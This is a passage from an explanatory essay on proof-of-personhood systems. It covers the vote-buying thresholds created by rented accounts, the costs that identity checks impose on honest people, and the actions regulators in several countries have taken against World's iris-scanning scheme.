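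A binding vote is the hardest case because a small group can gain a lot from changing the result. If all the accounts vote and one buyer controls the 64,000 unsound ones, the buyer can overturn a result of up to about 53% to 47% among the sound accounts. If only 30% of the sound accounts vote, the buyer can overturn a result of up to about 61% to 39%.

The organisers could require more than a simple majority. At full turnout, a proposal that gets 53.3% of all votes must have the support of most sound accounts, even if every unsound account voted for it. The threshold would have to be about 61% if 20% of accounts were rented, and over 70% if 40% were. Higher thresholds also make it easier for a buyer to use the accounts to block proposals. If the threshold were 55% and 5% of accounts were rented, opponents who controlled the unsound accounts could block a proposal if only about 41% of the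 sound accounts also voted against it.

Using 5% for a vote is optimistic in any case, because a rate measured in an ordinary month is a poor guide to the week before a decision worth millions, when buyers will offer more. Organisers can reasonably use such a system for advisory polls or reversible decisions, but they would need much stronger protection against vote-buying before using it in a national election.

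### People who pay for the check

Any check also burdens honest people, and the error budget leaves this out. If 2% of a million people entitled to the $20 payment can't pass the check, they lose a total of $400,000 a month, more than the fund loses to fakes and duplicates. A stricter check could easily save the fund money by excluding the people who need the payment most.

The Clear Human Web excludes everyone without an EU identity record, including many foreigners, and everyone without a device that can run the wallet. It also gives the state a new power to cut people off from every site that requires tokens, because a person whose record is revoked can't get more once their current ones expire. If the state runs the issuer, it also knows who collects tokens and how often, though not which sites they visit. Each token identifies its issuer, so if every country has its own issuer, websites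 can tell which country a visitor's record comes from. Websites can also use a visitor's network address to link visits that the tokens keep separate.

Supporters of such systems can fairly reply that people already reveal more than this. A website checking whether a visitor is over 18 may ask for a photograph of a passport, which shows a name, a face and a birthday. Zero-knowledge proofs and blind signatures are a clear improvement if they replace such requests, but they make matters worse if websites that used to ask for nothing start demanding a credential because it has become easy.

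Critics also worry about leaks of the underlying records. *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, by the research group New Design Congress, describes how hostile actors have dumped leaked identity records online during the war between Russia and Ukraine, and how core identity systems there have become liabilities. A blind signature doesn't protect anyone from a leak of the register the issuer relied on.

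### Regulators and the iris

Regulators in several countries have decided that World's iris scans burden people too much. In late 2025 the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered World's developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop processing personal data there. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the commission found that paying people for scans was undue influence, and that collecting irises was "excessive and not necessary" for proof of humanity. Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data* quotes a deputy commissioner as saying that "the lure of compensation" had compromised people's consent.

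Colombia went further in October 2025, ordering an "immediate and permanent" closure and the deletion of iris templates, as Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reported. Thai regulators blocked the scans the following month and told the company to delete 1.2 million it had already collected, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*. In January 2026, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed that the company had deleted Kenyans' biometric data after a High Court ruling (OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026)). On 13 February 2026, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, Spain's data regulator warned that the scans could violate EU data protection law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*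 notes that this was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law.

The company disputes much of this. Its representative in the Philippines said, "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data", and the company warned that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection against scams and identity theft (Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025)). In December 2024 a German regulator found that World broke EU law, and the company's chief privacy officer replied that the finding concerned an old database of irises that it no longer kept (Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*). World's newer system, which splits the codes between parties, is much safer than a single database. But the parties can still use the pieces together to recognise a person's eyes, so a regulator can reasonably treat the pieces as biometric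 data.

The Philippine commission's claim that iris scans are unnecessary is right for some uses and doubtful for others. A site that only needs to keep out bots doesn't need to know whether a visitor has enrolled before, so it doesn't need iris scans. A fund that pays everyone once does need to find duplicates among millions of people, and iris scans do that far more accurately than face scans. The fund could use a state register instead, but only for people listed in it.

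The commission's objection to payment is a bigger problem for the field as a whole. One of the main reasons to verify unique humans is to pay them all the same amount, and the commission held that offering money for a scan undermines consent to it. An issuer could separate the payment from the scan by letting people collect the money with some other proof, such as an identity document.

Deletion orders also conflict with the search for duplicates. If World deletes the iris codes of 1.2 million Thais but leaves their credentials working, any of them could enrol again in another country and hold two World IDs. To prevent that, World would have to cancel their credentials too.
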